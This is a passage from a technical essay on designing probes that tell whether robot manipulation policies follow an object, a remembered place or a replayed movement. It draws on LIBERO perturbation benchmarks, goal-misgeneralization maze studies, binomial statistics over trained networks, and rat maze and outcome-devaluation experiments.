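A robot's success rate depends on both which object it went for and how well it handled that object. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, scored the two separately on 50 simulated tasks. They recorded whether the gripper came within a small radius of the correct object, whether it grasped the object, and whether it finished the task. A fine-tuned version of π0, a widely used vision-language-action model, came near the correct object in 84.5 percent of episodes, grasped it in 54.4 percent and finished the task in 30.4 percent. The success rate alone would suggest that the model misunderstood the instruction most of the time.

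This measure of intention is generous because it credits a gripper that passes over the correct object on its way to another one. A probe also needs a score for the rival target. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) sorts real-robot trials into those in which the robot went for the object it was told to get, those in which it went for a different object familiar from training, and those in which it sat idle or headed for nothing in particular.

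A probe should have at least three outcomes: the agent reaches the intended target, the rival rule's target, or neither. The third is needed because an agent with the wrong goal should still arrive where that goal predicts, while an arm that stops in midair or knocks over the basket hasn't shown any goal. If the experimenter records only "bottle" and "not bottle", that arm gets the same score as one that goes smoothly to the bottle's old spot.

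"Neither" usually points to incompetence or confusion, but where those trials ended may reveal a rule that wasn't on the list. Kleinknecht and colleagues had three mice that failed to learn a left turn and scored 17 percent or less, when guessing would have given 50 percent. The mice were consistently turning right into the wrong arm, then turning around and swimming straight across to the platform, a rule the experimenters hadn't listed. If a robot arm's failed reaches are scattered over the table, the robot is probably confused, but if they all end at one spot, the list of rules is probably incomplete.

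An arm can also reach a target by accident, as the CoinRun agents did with the coin. To estimate how often this happens, one can mark out an empty zone of the same size at a similar distance and count how many times the hand enters it.

The experimenter should define what counts as a choice before looking at any results. In the fornix study, a rat had chosen an arm once it put a hind foot inside. Kleinknecht and colleagues required the whole body except the tail to be inside the arm. Either definition is acceptable. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives a sample report on two cloned policies that put an energy bar on a tray. The report includes the exact condition for success and notes that collisions didn't count as failures. The evaluator took no part in collecting data or training the policies. For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous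 Manipulation* (2025), a second group checked the evaluators' scoring and corrected it for five trials.

First choice and time spent can disagree, as they did for some of Whyte's rats. The first choice is usually the better main measure because the animal makes it before discovering that the food or platform is gone, while time spent also reflects what the animal does afterward. A rat that first repeats its turn and then searches the old location for most of the trial probably knows the location too, although the turn guided its first move. The same goes for an arm that closes on air and then moves across to the bottle. The experimenter should report both measures but choose the main one beforehand. Choosing afterward gives two chances of a false positive, which can raise a 5 percent risk to nearly 10 percent.

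### Telling a wrong goal from a lost agent

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses both rescoring by the suspected goal and a separate test of competence. In one of its simulated mazes, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner during training. The suspected substitute goal, or proxy, is to reach that corner.

The researchers first ran the trained agents on 256 levels with the cheese in the corner, where the same route leads to both goals. High scores there showed that the agents could find their way through a maze. They then ran 256 levels with the cheese placed at random and scored the same behavior both for reaching the cheese and for reaching the corner. When training had included too few levels with the cheese outside the corner, agents scored low for the cheese and high for the corner, whereas agents that couldn't navigate would have scored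 low on both.

These agents learned from reward, but the method is easy to apply to agents trained by imitation because the scoring happens after training. An evaluator can write one scoring rule for getting the bottle and another for reaching its old spot, then apply both to the trained policy.

The program placed walls at random, so some levels had no route to the cheese, and even a perfect agent would have scored below the maximum. Agents trained entirely on levels with randomly placed cheese showed what score was realistic. A similar check is useful with a robot. A person can operate the arm by remote control to confirm that it can reach the bottle in its new position.

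The other detail is what ends a trial. In the corner maze, a mouse can visit the corner and then reach the cheese, which scores on both goals. In a second maze, the proxy was a dish that sat under the cheese during training, and touching either one ended the level, so the mouse had to choose between them, like a rat at the junction of a T-maze.

Some proxies are hard to score. In a third maze, agents needed keys to open chests, and the researchers suspected that the agents were collecting keys as an end in itself. The researchers settled for counting the keys an agent carried in levels with only three chests, where any key beyond the third was useless.

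### How many networks, not how many episodes

Suppose a laboratory trains ten networks separately on the same task, and nine of them go to the bottle on a swap test. If each network were equally likely to follow either rule, how often would ten networks split at least this unevenly, in either direction? For $k$ of $n$ networks, where $k$ is the larger group, the two-sided binomial test gives

$$p = 2\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

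For nine of ten, the sum includes the 10 ways of getting nine and the one way of getting ten, out of 1,024 equally likely patterns. Doubling 11/1,024 gives a $p$ of about 0.02. For eight of ten, the count rises to 56 and $p$ to about 0.11.

| Networks following the same rule | Two-sided $p$ |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.06 |
| 6 of 6 | 0.03 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.11 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.02 |
| 10 of 12 | 0.04 |

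Five networks are too few to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, even if they all agree. Ten can also be too few. If a training method really produced bottle-followers 80 percent of the time, a sample of ten would include the nine or more needed to reach the threshold only 38 percent of the time. Eight out of ten is therefore weak evidence for a preference, but not evidence that the method lacks one. The seven-to-five split among the mice has a $p$ of about 0.77. After the experimenters moved the platform and retrained the same mice for a week, eleven of the twelve chose the location on a second probe, which gives a $p$ of about 0.006.

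Running more episodes does not make up for testing few networks, just as running more trials on one rat does not make up for testing few rats. Suppose one network goes to the bottle in 190 of 200 episodes. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 91 to 98 percent, but it applies only to that network. A second network, trained on the same demonstrations from different random starting weights, might go to the old spot every time, and the 200 episodes don't help estimate how likely that is.

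Pooling the episodes of several networks makes the mistake harder to spot. If nine networks always go to the bottle and a tenth never does, 200 episodes from each give 1,800 bottle choices out of 2,000. Treating those choices as independent gives an estimated rate between about 89 and 91 percent. But if the sample is the ten networks, the share of networks produced by the method that follow the bottle could be anywhere from 56 to nearly 100 percent.

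Gao and colleagues say that the kind of repetition should match the claim. Repeated trials show how much one policy varies when it runs, and repeated training shows how much the method varies. Robotics papers often have few training runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, points out that in one benchmark covering hundreds of test sets, each baseline policy was trained once. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) trained its policies three times and reported the variation between training runs separately from the uncertainty over episodes. The word "seed" does not always refer to a training run. In *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), for example, the ten "rollout seeds" set the starting scenes and do not represent ten separately trained networks.

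Networks can also be less independent than they look. Ten copies of one pretrained model, each fine-tuned with its own random seed, show only what fine-tuning does to that model. If all ten learned from the same recordings, a quirk in those recordings may have affected them all.

Sometimes one network is the right sample, as when a factory wants to know whether the robot it has bought will grab the wrong part. The factory should test that robot many times. The review suggests about 100 real episodes per condition, enough to estimate a success rate to within about ten percentage points either way. Gao and colleagues calculate that telling a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. Probes that compare rules usually need fewer trials, because the rules predict opposite choices.

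The experimenter should choose the number of networks and episodes in advance. Adding more until $p$ drops below 0.05 raises the false positive rate above 5 percent. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) provides a test that allows for checking results along the way and stopping early, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to graded scores.

### What an average can hide

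Kleinknecht and colleagues also trained mice with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for place learning, to find one location from two starts. Most of these mice made the same turn on every trial, so they were right every time from one start and wrong every time from the other. The group was right barely more than half the time on average, which could be mistaken for guessing.

An average of 50 percent across networks is just as ambiguous. Half of the networks may always go to the bottle and the other half to the old spot. Or every network may go to the bottle half the time, either unpredictably or because it uses one rule when the bottle is on the left and another when it is on the right. These cases need different fixes, so the results should show each network separately, broken down by start, side and object.

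The episodes for one network must also differ. Many policies always give the same output for the same input, so 20 identical starts in a simulator may amount to one trial. Slightly varying the starting positions of the hand and the objects avoids this.

### Small steps, and probes during training

A graded probe moves the bottle by several distances, such as 2, 5, 10 and 20 cm, and records where the hand ends up each time. The hand will stay at the old spot if the policy follows a place rule, and will move as far as the bottle does if it follows an object rule. A policy that goes to the usual spot and corrects over the last few centimeters will follow small shifts but fail abruptly on larger ones. Testing only a 2 cm shift would make that policy seem to follow the object, and testing only a 20 cm shift would hide its ability to correct.

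Some policies may blend the two targets and reach for a point between them. With the bottle moved 20 cm, that reach would count as "neither", but the graded series would show the hand moving half as far as the bottle each time. Zones with a radius of 4 cm around the two targets overlap until the bottle has moved more than 8 cm, so landing position is the only useful score for smaller shifts.

The minimax-regret study did something similar in two dimensions. It kept the maze layout and starting point fixed, put the cheese in each of 122 positions in turn, and mapped the agent's score for each position. Agents from better training methods generally scored well with the cheese in more positions, but some maps had blind spots where an otherwise reliable agent failed. Testing only one position could have hit a blind spot or missed them all. Each map covers one network, the first of eight trained,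 so it shows what can happen but not how often.

The timing of a probe matters because the preferred rule can change with practice. Probing a rat partway through training may influence what it learns next, so the cleanest design uses a separate group of rats for each stage. With networks, an experimenter can save a copy at each stage and probe the copies while the original continues training undisturbed. All the copies saved from one network still count as one network. It makes sense to choose the stages beforehand, for example when the network first meets the criterion and again after two and four times as much training.

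### A protocol for a behavior-cloned gripper

The following version tests whether a gripper goes to a named object or to the spot where that object stood in training.

1. **Set up the task.** Put a bottle and a soup can on two spots equally far from the hand's starting position, with two other objects elsewhere on the table. Train twelve networks, each from its own random starting weights. Twelve allows three for each combination of target (bottle or soup) and side (left or right). In any one network's demonstrations, the target always stands on the same side.
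2. **Write down the rules of scoring.** Fix the target zones, the main measure, the number of episodes and every threshold below before the first probe.
3. **Check competence.** Admit a network once it succeeds in 45 of 50 unchanged episodes, and report how many never do. Confirm by remote control that the arm can grasp both objects on both spots.
4. **Run the episodes.** Freeze the weights. Give each network 20 unchanged episodes, 20 in which the target and its rival have exchanged positions, and 20 in which the two other objects have exchanged positions. Mix the three kinds in random order, vary the exact positions slightly, and clear the policy's history each time. Keep the operator from knowing which network is running.
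5. **Score the first choice.** Have a program read the hand's recorded path and note which zone it enters first: the target's new position, its old spot, or neither. Record grasps and completed tasks separately.
6. **Classify each network.** Assign a rule if the hand makes the same choice in at least 16 of 20 swap episodes and goes to the target in at least 16 of 20 episodes of each control. A network that chose at random between the two spots would reach 16 on the swap only about once in 85 attempts. Leave the rest unclassified.
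7. **Count networks.** If all twelve are classifiable, ten must follow the same rule to give a $p$ below 0.05. Report unclassified networks next to the result, because dropping them can flatter it: eight networks that agree and four that are unclassified give a $p$ of 0.008.
8. **Follow up.** If the networks go to the old spot, repeat the probe with that spot empty, in case they merely confuse the two objects. Then move the arm's start or its base, depending on the format of its commands, to separate a remembered place from a replayed movement. If they go to the target, use graded shifts to find out how far it can move before they lose it.

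The first seven steps take 1,320 episodes, or about 44 hours of robot time at two minutes per episode. A laboratory that can train only one network can still run the same episodes on it, but the conclusion will apply only to that network.

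## Moving the target: what robot policies do

Almost every recent vision-language-action model has a published score on LIBERO, the simulated benchmark in which an arm reached for the missing salad dressing. LIBERO contains 130 tasks, such as putting a bowl on a stove or a carton of milk in a basket. Each task has 50 human demonstrations. Published scores usually cover 40 of these tasks, in four suites of ten: Spatial, Object, Goal and LIBERO-10, which has the longer tasks.

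In LIBERO, the 50 demonstrations of a task use almost the same layout, as Singh and Kanjilal note in *RageVLA* (2026). Finding the carton of milk, going to its usual spot and repeating the usual movement therefore all work, both in training and in the standard test. This makes LIBERO a dual-solution task, like Blodgett and McCutchan's maze.

### What each change can show

Two altered versions of LIBERO appeared in October 2025. LIBERO-PRO, by Zhou and colleagues, moves, replaces and removes objects. LIBERO-Plus, by Fei, Wang and colleagues, also changes the camera and the arm's starting pose. The table shows where three rules would send the hand after each change, assuming the robot's commands are steps rather than absolute positions.

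| Change at test | Response rule | Place rule | Object rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target moves, old spot stays empty | old spot | old spot | target |
| Target and another object exchange positions | other object | other object | target |
| Another object replaces the target | replacement | replacement | no prediction |
| Target disappears | old spot | old spot | no prediction |
| Arm starts elsewhere, target stays put | misses the target | target | target |
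| Camera or table changes | target | target | target |

Moving the target, with or without an exchange, most clearly separates the object rule from the other two. Removing the target shows less, because an agent that pursues a missing bottle has no better place to search than the bottle's usual spot. Rats in the Morris water task also search the old location after the experimenter has taken the platform away, and researchers don't conclude that the rats were indifferent to the platform. Replacing the bottle with soup has a similar weakness, because the scene no longer contains a correct choice.

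Starting the arm somewhere else distinguishes the response rule from the other two, but doesn't distinguish those two from each other. Changing the camera angle or the table controls for unfamiliarity.

### Exchanging two objects

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, an open model with about seven billion parameters, as well as π0 and its successor π0.5, which was trained on broader data. Each model ran 50 episodes of every task under every change. Each entry below covers 2,000 episodes and is a success rate averaged over the four suites.

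| Model | Standard tasks | Objects look different | Different table | Objects exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 97% | 93% | 68% | 0% |
| π0 | 92% | 91% | 39% | under 1% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 96% | 53% | 21% |

OpenVLA did not complete a single task after an exchange. Its results with a different table help show whether any unfamiliar scene would have had the same effect. With a new table, OpenVLA still succeeded 98 percent of the time on the Goal tasks and 89 percent on the Spatial tasks, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for its failures on those tasks after an exchange. But on the Object tasks, the new table alone reduced its success to zero, so its failure after an exchange is little evidence of which rule it had learned. The LIBERO-10 tasks don't help much either, because Singh and Kanjilal found that five of the ten already take place on the "new" table.

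π0 lost more than half of its successes when only the table changed. Some of its failures after an exchange may therefore be due to general fragility.

The 21 percent for π0.5 is an average over 40 tasks with very uneven results. The model failed in all 50 episodes on 25 tasks, succeeded only once on each of three others, and succeeded at least 88 percent of the time on seven. For example, it put the barbecue sauce in the basket in every episode but never put the milk there, although it had a perfect score on both in the standard layout. It put the bowl in the top drawer 94 percent of the time but never put it on the plate.

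So π0.5 handles some exchanges almost perfectly and most of them not at all. One likely reason is that each task has its own pair of objects, and the distance between them determines how far the target moves. The average therefore combines 40 probes of unequal difficulty, and a model that corrects its reach over short distances could pass those where the target moves only a little.

### Moving the target by degrees

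LIBERO-PRO also includes a graded test for the ten Object tasks, in which the target moves in fixed steps along one axis of the table. Zhou and colleagues reported that the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the target moved more than 0.2 units, while π0.5 kept some success up to 0.4. They did not define the unit, but Singh and Kanjilal worked out from the benchmark's files that 0.1 units is 7 cm, so the two limits are 14 and 28 cm.

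Singh and Kanjilal then ran the published π0.5 model again, with 200 episodes at each distance along each axis. It had succeeded in all 200 episodes with the target in its usual position.

| Target moved by | Success along the first axis | Success along the second axis |
|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 91% | 92% |
| 14 cm | 60% | 61% |
| 21 cm | 40% | 19% |
| 28 cm | 11% | 7% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 0% |

The decline is most consistent with a policy that heads for the usual area and corrects its course when the target is near enough. Neither a strict place rule nor a strict object rule fits these numbers. A hand following a place rule would go to the old spot, so it should nearly always have missed when the target moved 7 cm, about the width of a soup can. A model that located the named object should have done about as well at 28 cm as at 7 cm, as long as the arm could reach.

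The decline may also look smooth because the percentages are averages over ten tasks, each of which could have its own sharp limit. If π0.5 fails abruptly at 10 cm on one task and at 20 cm on another, the average will still decline gradually. Its nearly all-or-nothing results after exchanges make this plausible. Success rates for each task at each distance would show whether this explanation is correct.

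Some of the failures at the longest distances were unavoidable. At 35 cm along the first axis, the target was out of the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. Along the second axis, the basket was missing from the table in one task at 28 cm and in four at 35 cm, where another task would not load. Half of the episodes at 35 cm were therefore impossible for any policy, but π0.5 also failed in all the others. At 28 cm along the first axis, where π0.5 succeeded in only 11 percent of episodes, every episode was possible, and Singh and Kanjilal's own policy, trained with objects in random positions, succeeded in 87 percent.

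### Moving the arm instead

Fei and colleagues changed the arm's starting pose by altering its joint angles by varying amounts, and did not change the target. In their first comparison, of ten models, the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more accurate version of OpenVLA, fell from 97 percent on the standard tasks to 37 percent with the altered poses. The success rate of π0 fell from 94 to 7 percent.

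Newer models have not solved this problem. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several models from 2026 on the final version of the benchmark, which has 10,030 altered tasks. The models had trained only on standard LIBERO demonstrations. Shi and colleagues' own model, FlowMem, reuses stored internal computations from earlier successes.

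| Model | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Layout changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (2024) | 14% | 6% | 69% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 56% | 32% | 74% |
| MemoryVLA (2026) | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| MergeVLA (2026) | 62% | 45% | 75% |
| VLA-Adapter (2026) | 6% | 29% | 69% |
| LaST₀ (2026) | 80% | 36% | 69% |
| FlowMem (2026) | 88% | 37% | 71% |

These percentages are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often a random change would cause a failure, because Fei and colleagues excluded candidate tasks from the benchmark if all or most of their models could solve them.

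If the commands are steps, the response rule predicts a low score with a displaced arm. But moving the camera lowered π0's score almost as much, even though it doesn't change the correct movement. FlowMem gives better evidence that the starting pose itself matters, because it succeeded 88 percent of the time with a moved camera and only 37 percent with a moved arm. Fei and colleagues found a similar gap after training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 further trajectories, which included new camera angles, lighting, textures and other changes, but no new starting poses. Success rose from 56 to 93 percent with a moved camera, but only from 22 to 30 percent with a moved arm.

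A policy can fail from a new starting pose for reasons other than replay. New joint angles can tilt the hand as well as displace it, and they put the arm in postures that are absent from the demonstrations. A policy could locate the target correctly and still fail to reach it from such a posture. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* provides some evidence for replay, since commands given as absolute positions held up better after this kind of change than commands given as steps.

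The models seem unlikely to be blindly replaying a stored sequence of movements, because their success fell to almost zero when Fei and colleagues fed them entirely black images. However, such images are also very unfamiliar, so they might disrupt even a policy that normally makes little use of camera images. When the researchers blacked out only the camera that views the whole scene and left the one on the robot's wrist working, three models succeeded in 43, 44 and 67 percent of episodes. Perhaps these models made a practiced reach and used the wrist camera to correct it near the end. The wrist camera may also have shown enough of the table from the start.

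The layout scores are much higher, at around 70 percent, but they don't by themselves show that these models follow moved objects, because the layout category combines two changes. In some tasks Fei and colleagues added irrelevant objects to the scene, and in others they shifted and turned the target. When they scored the two separately, extra objects caused only a marginal drop for five of the models, while moving the target caused a large one. A policy that goes to a remembered place should not be affected by a new object elsewhere on the table, so it can do well on the tasks with added objects.

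The effects of different changes also don't necessarily add up. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times with each of several changes and with pairs of them, and success under a pair was consistently lower than would be expected from the separate effects.

### A total that rewards replay

LIBERO-PRO summarizes a model by averaging its success rates over five kinds of change and four suites. OpenVLA's total is 0.52, but Singh and Kanjilal point out that the model had no successes on exchanged objects or changed tasks. The total alone could therefore give the impression that OpenVLA copes with about half of what the benchmark changes.

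Of the 20 scores in the average, eight come from exchanging objects or changing the task. The other twelve come from changing how objects look, how the instruction is worded or what table the robot works at, and in all of these the target's position and the task are the same as in training. A policy that repeated its training perfectly and ignored everything else could score 1 on each of those twelve and 0 on the other eight, for an average of 0.60.

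π0.5 has a total of 0.53, practically the same as OpenVLA's, even though it succeeded after a fifth of the exchanges and OpenVLA after none. OpenVLA makes up the difference by doing better with new tables. Averaging only the eight scores from exchanged objects and changed tasks gives 0.00 for OpenVLA and 0.11 for π0.5. Three other models on the public leaderboard, MolmoAct, NORA and X-VLA, have totals between 0.40 and 0.46, but none averages more than 0.04 on those eight scores.

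### Which instruction did the robot receive?

The changed-task scores have a separate problem. These tests keep the objects in their usual positions but give the robot a different task, such as picking up the bowl instead of the bottle. π0.5 scores 0.01 on the leaderboard, so it appears to almost never follow the new instruction.

Singh and Kanjilal found that the robot may never have received the new instruction. The benchmark stores it inside a task file, but the standard loading program takes the instruction from the file's name, which still describes the old task. With this program, the robot is told to fetch the bottle while the scoring rule checks for the bowl, so a robot that followed this instruction perfectly would score zero.

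An independent re-evaluation of π0.5, posted in a discussion thread about the benchmark's code, compared the two sources of instructions over 100 episodes per task. The model scored 0.04 with the old instruction from the file name and 0.26 with the new one. Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which instruction each leaderboard entry used, and they did not repeat the re-evaluation themselves. Even so, the original score of 0.01 is not reliable evidence that π0.5 ignores instructions.

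The same fault could inflate the scores for reworded instructions. If the loading program supplies the original wording, the reworded test merely repeats the standard one. In the re-evaluation, π0.5 did receive the new wording and still scored 0.96, so its score seems sound.

Even with the correct instruction, π0.5 failed about three times in four, with success rates ranging from 0.53 on Spatial tasks to 0.10 on Object tasks. Fei and colleagues ran a similar test on the Object suite. They changed the instructions, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, and success fell nearly to zero for the models they tested.

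### Where the arm went

Most of these results are counts of completed tasks, so a score of zero after an exchange shows that the model did not follow the target successfully, but it does not show that the model went to the old spot. The results for graded shifts and altered starting poses have the same limitation.

Zhou and colleagues looked at some of the paths, and their evidence for the salad-dressing reaches is a set of pictures showing nearly the same movement even after the instruction was replaced with a string of meaningless letters. But the pictures are examples from one task, and the researchers do not report how often the arm went to the old spot.

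Fei and colleagues examined recordings of the tests in which they changed the instruction. In nearly all of them, the arm still carried out its original task. For example, when told to pick up the butter, it picked up the alphabet soup. This rules out simple confusion, but it doesn't show which rule in the table the arm was following. The soup hadn't moved, so the arm would have done the same thing whether its rule was to go for the soup, go to that position or repeat the same reach.

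The strongest evidence still comes from Zhang and colleagues, who recorded where the arm went and found that five of six models returned to the old position. Together with the failures after exchanges, this strongly suggests that many models trained on fixed layouts do not follow an object to a new place on the table. The evidence that they remember a place rather than partly replay a movement is much weaker, because the arm usually started from its familiar pose.

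One test could separate all three rules in a simulator if the experimenter records where the hand ends up. Suppose the arm starts 10 cm to the left of its usual position and the target moves 20 cm farther from the robot. Replaying the usual steps along the room's axes would bring the hand 10 cm to the left of the target's old spot, a place rule would bring it to the old spot, and an object rule would bring it to the target. LIBERO-Plus already has 1,550 tasks with altered starting poses, and saving the hand's path during those runs would take little extra work. The results for paired changes suggest that more runs would end in none of the three places than after a single change, so the experimenter would need extra episodes.

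### A real arm and two vegetables' worth of data

In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a small physical arm to turn a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana back by 5 cm. They collected the same number of demonstrations for each task and placed both objects in random positions, so the arm could not have succeeded in training by remembering a location or repeating a fixed movement.

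π0.5, another model called OTTER and the researchers' own model all performed these two tasks almost perfectly. π0.5 can evidently learn to reach for an object in varying positions when the demonstrations require it. Its trouble with displaced groceries in LIBERO therefore probably owes a good deal to the fixed layouts it trained on, although the robots and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

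Tsagkas and colleagues then swapped which skill went with which object, for instance by asking the arm to turn the banana. Their own model, which processes an object's location separately from the skill, usually succeeded, while π0.5 and OTTER did not. The random positions had removed the link between an object and a spot on the table, but every demonstration with the carrot still showed the arm turning it.

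## Changing what is wanted: does the goal matter to the agent?

A robot arm that finds a carrot anywhere on the table and turns it may still be acting from habit, with the sight of the carrot triggering the reach and the turn. A rat that returns to the west arm of the maze from a new start may also be acting from habit. The view to the west might simply attract a rat that has often eaten there, even if it no longer wants the food.

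Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it depends on both what the animal expects the action to bring and how much the animal wants that now. In outcome devaluation, the experimenter makes the reward unwanted, away from the task, and then checks whether the trained behavior changes. Moving the start or the target can show what guides a movement, but it doesn't change what the animal wants.

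### Making the food unwanted

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reported the effect in hungry rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. After training, the experimenters let some of the rats eat pellets and then injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. Over several pairings, these rats ate fewer pellets than a second group, which ate pellets and became ill at separate times. The experimenters then gave both groups the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced pellets. The rats that had become ill after eating pellets pressed less than the second group.

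Withholding the pellets is essential because if pressing still produced them, a rat could taste one, dislike it, and press less through ordinary habit learning. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately to press less, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. The second group controls for the illness itself and for the decline in pressing that occurs whenever food stops coming.

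If the rats had kept pressing as before, that would not have proved that pressing was a habit. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. Some of the rats became ill right after their only session with sugar water. The next day, these rats performed the second action less than rats that had become ill six hours after the session, but they performed the first action no less. In a further experiment, rats that tasted the sugar water again after the illness reduced the first action too.

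A rat may therefore keep working for a food because it hasn't yet learned that it dislikes the food. The same can happen when a rat becomes less hungry. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on how much they pressed a lever when no food was delivered, unless they had already eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. Before calling a behavior a habit, an experimenter needs separate evidence that the reward has lost its value for that animal.

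### Chocolate pellets in a T-maze

*The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze* (Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor, 2018) combined devaluation with the probe from the opposite arm. The researchers trained 32 rats on a dual-solution task in a T-maze, with chocolate-flavored pellets as the reward. To qualify for the probe, a rat had to make fewer than four errors over two sessions and get the first run of each session right. Seven rats failed to qualify, and the researchers dropped another because they had assigned it the wrong arm in one session. The other 24 needed about 38 runs on average.

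Before each probe, a rat spent an hour alone with as much as it wanted of either the chocolate pellets or its ordinary diet. Eating a lot of one food makes that food less attractive for a while. The ordinary meal controlled for fullness, since it also reduced hunger but left the pellets attractive. The rat then started from the opposite arm, with no food in the maze. Every rat had one probe after each type of meal, on separate days with retraining in between, and half had the pellet meal first.

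| Meal before the probe | Went to the old place | Repeated the old turn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diet | 14 | 10 |
| Chocolate pellets | 6 | 18 |

The 14-to-10 split could easily be chance (the two-sided binomial test gives a $p$ of about 0.54), while the 6-to-18 split is unlikely to be ($p$ of about 0.02). But one significant result and one non-significant result don't establish that the two conditions differ. Kosaki and colleagues tested for a difference with McNemar's test, which sets aside the rats that chose the same way both times and compares how many of the others switched in each direction. The result was significant at the 0.05 level. At least eight rats must have gone to the old place after the ordinary meal and repeated the old turn after the pellets. Nine of the 12 rats in each half of the group repeated the turn after the pellets, so the order of the meals made no difference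 to the second row of the table.

Kosaki and colleagues conclude that the rats had learned both the place rule and the turn rule to some extent, and that only the place rule depended on wanting the pellets. Once a rat had eaten its fill of pellets, it followed the turn rule instead.

The rats still ran after the pellet meal, although a rat that ran only for the pellets could have stayed where it was. They took 11.7 seconds on average to reach the end of an arm, compared with 9.8 seconds after the ordinary meal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Devaluation changed which way the rats went, but there is little sign that it made them less willing to run.

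Avoidance of the pellets could also explain the choices. From the opposite start, repeating the old turn leads to the arm that never held pellets, so a rat that knew where the pellets had been and wanted to avoid them would go there too. Kosaki and colleagues think this unlikely, because the same rats had shown no strong preference for the old place when they still wanted pellets, and rats avoiding a food should have been slower to run. Both arguments are reasonable, but a more direct check would be to start the rats from their usual arm after the pellet meal, where a habit would produce the usual turn and avoidance the opposite one.

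De Leonibus and colleagues ran a probe of that kind in 2011 with mice that had trained for much longer. When the mice started from the usual arm, devaluation did not change their choices, which fits a habit, although the long training may have produced it. When they started from the opposite arm, devaluation made them repeat the old turn less. This seems to contradict the rat result, but Kosaki and colleagues point out that the mice continued their maze training during the six days when the researchers were making the food aversive. The mice therefore found this food at the end of the arm, which may have weakened the turn directly. Adams and Dickinson had avoided this problem by testing without pellets.

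### Rats without a hippocampus

If the turn is a habit, rats that rely on it should ignore devaluation. Kosaki and colleagues tested this by destroying the hippocampus in 12 rats, because rats without one are poor at learning places. Another ten had sham surgery, which left the brain intact. The maze stood in a different room, with uneven lighting, posters and a curtain to make places easier to recognize.

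The rats without a hippocampus mostly repeated the turn, whichever meal they had eaten, and the pellet meal didn't slow them down. Earlier lever-pressing studies had found that such rats still respond to devaluation, so the damage doesn't seem to remove their sense of a food's value. But their choices are weak evidence that they ignored devaluation here, because it had pushed the intact rats of the first experiment toward the turn, and these rats were already making that turn most of the time.

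In the second experiment, the rats with sham surgery mostly went to the old place after both meals, but they took longer to get there after the pellets. In the first experiment, devaluation had changed the rats' choices but not their speed. Kosaki and colleagues suggest that the sham group had barely learned the turn because the room was so rich in landmarks, so no habit was ready to take over and the rats went to the old place with less enthusiasm. Speed is a plausible measure, because Sage and Knowlton had found in 2000 that devaluation slowed rats in another maze without making their choices less accurate. Still, the explanation came after the results, and the evidence that devaluation slowed the sham group more than the damaged group was borderline ($p = 0.053$).

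### Where a robot's goal can be changed

A cloned policy has no hunger, so an experimenter has to change its goal through an input. In the formula for behavior cloning, this input is the task condition $g$, which is separate from the observations $h$. It may be a written instruction, an image of the desired result or a video of someone doing the task. The experimenter changes $g$, keeps the scene the same, and checks whether the action changes.

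The test can't be applied to a policy that has no input that could signal a change in what is wanted. The CoinRun agent sees only the level, so there was no way to tell it that coins had become worthless. The same is true of a robot arm trained on camera images alone to put one bottle in one basket. It might locate the bottle very flexibly, but it will put the bottle in the basket whether or not anyone still wants it there. Changing that requires retraining the arm or altering the scene.

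A policy can receive an input and still learn to ignore it. A robot that never received the new instruction is like a rat that hasn't yet tasted the bad food. This may have happened in LIBERO-PRO's changed-task tests, where the loading program took the instruction from the file name.

### Nonsense, silence and a different order

The arm went on fetching the salad dressing when Zhou and colleagues gave it meaningless letters such as "xxx". This doesn't show that it failed a devaluation test, because the letters don't convey that the dressing is unwanted. A canteen worker who has only ever served one dish might sensibly serve it after hearing a garbled order.

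Removing the instruction has the same limitation, but it shows how much a policy depends on it. *When Vision Overrides Language* reports success rates for three models on standard LIBERO tasks without instructions. With instructions, the same models succeeded 85 to 99 percent of the time on every suite.

| Model, without an instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
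| OpenVLA-OFT | 83% | 98% | 10% | 85% |
| π0 | 28% | 27% | 3% | 16% |
| π0.5 | 68% | 57% | 10% | 72% |

All ten tasks in the Goal suite use the same scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. A policy that always did the same task would score 10 percent. In the Object suite, by contrast, each target comes with its own arrangement of other objects, so a policy can identify the task from the layout alone.

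In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) used this difference to run a better test. They kept the scene fixed, gave the robot the instruction for another task possible in that scene, and checked which task, if any, it completed.

| Model, with another task's instruction | Goal: did the instructed task | Object: did the instructed task | Object: did the scene's usual task |
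|---|---|---|---|
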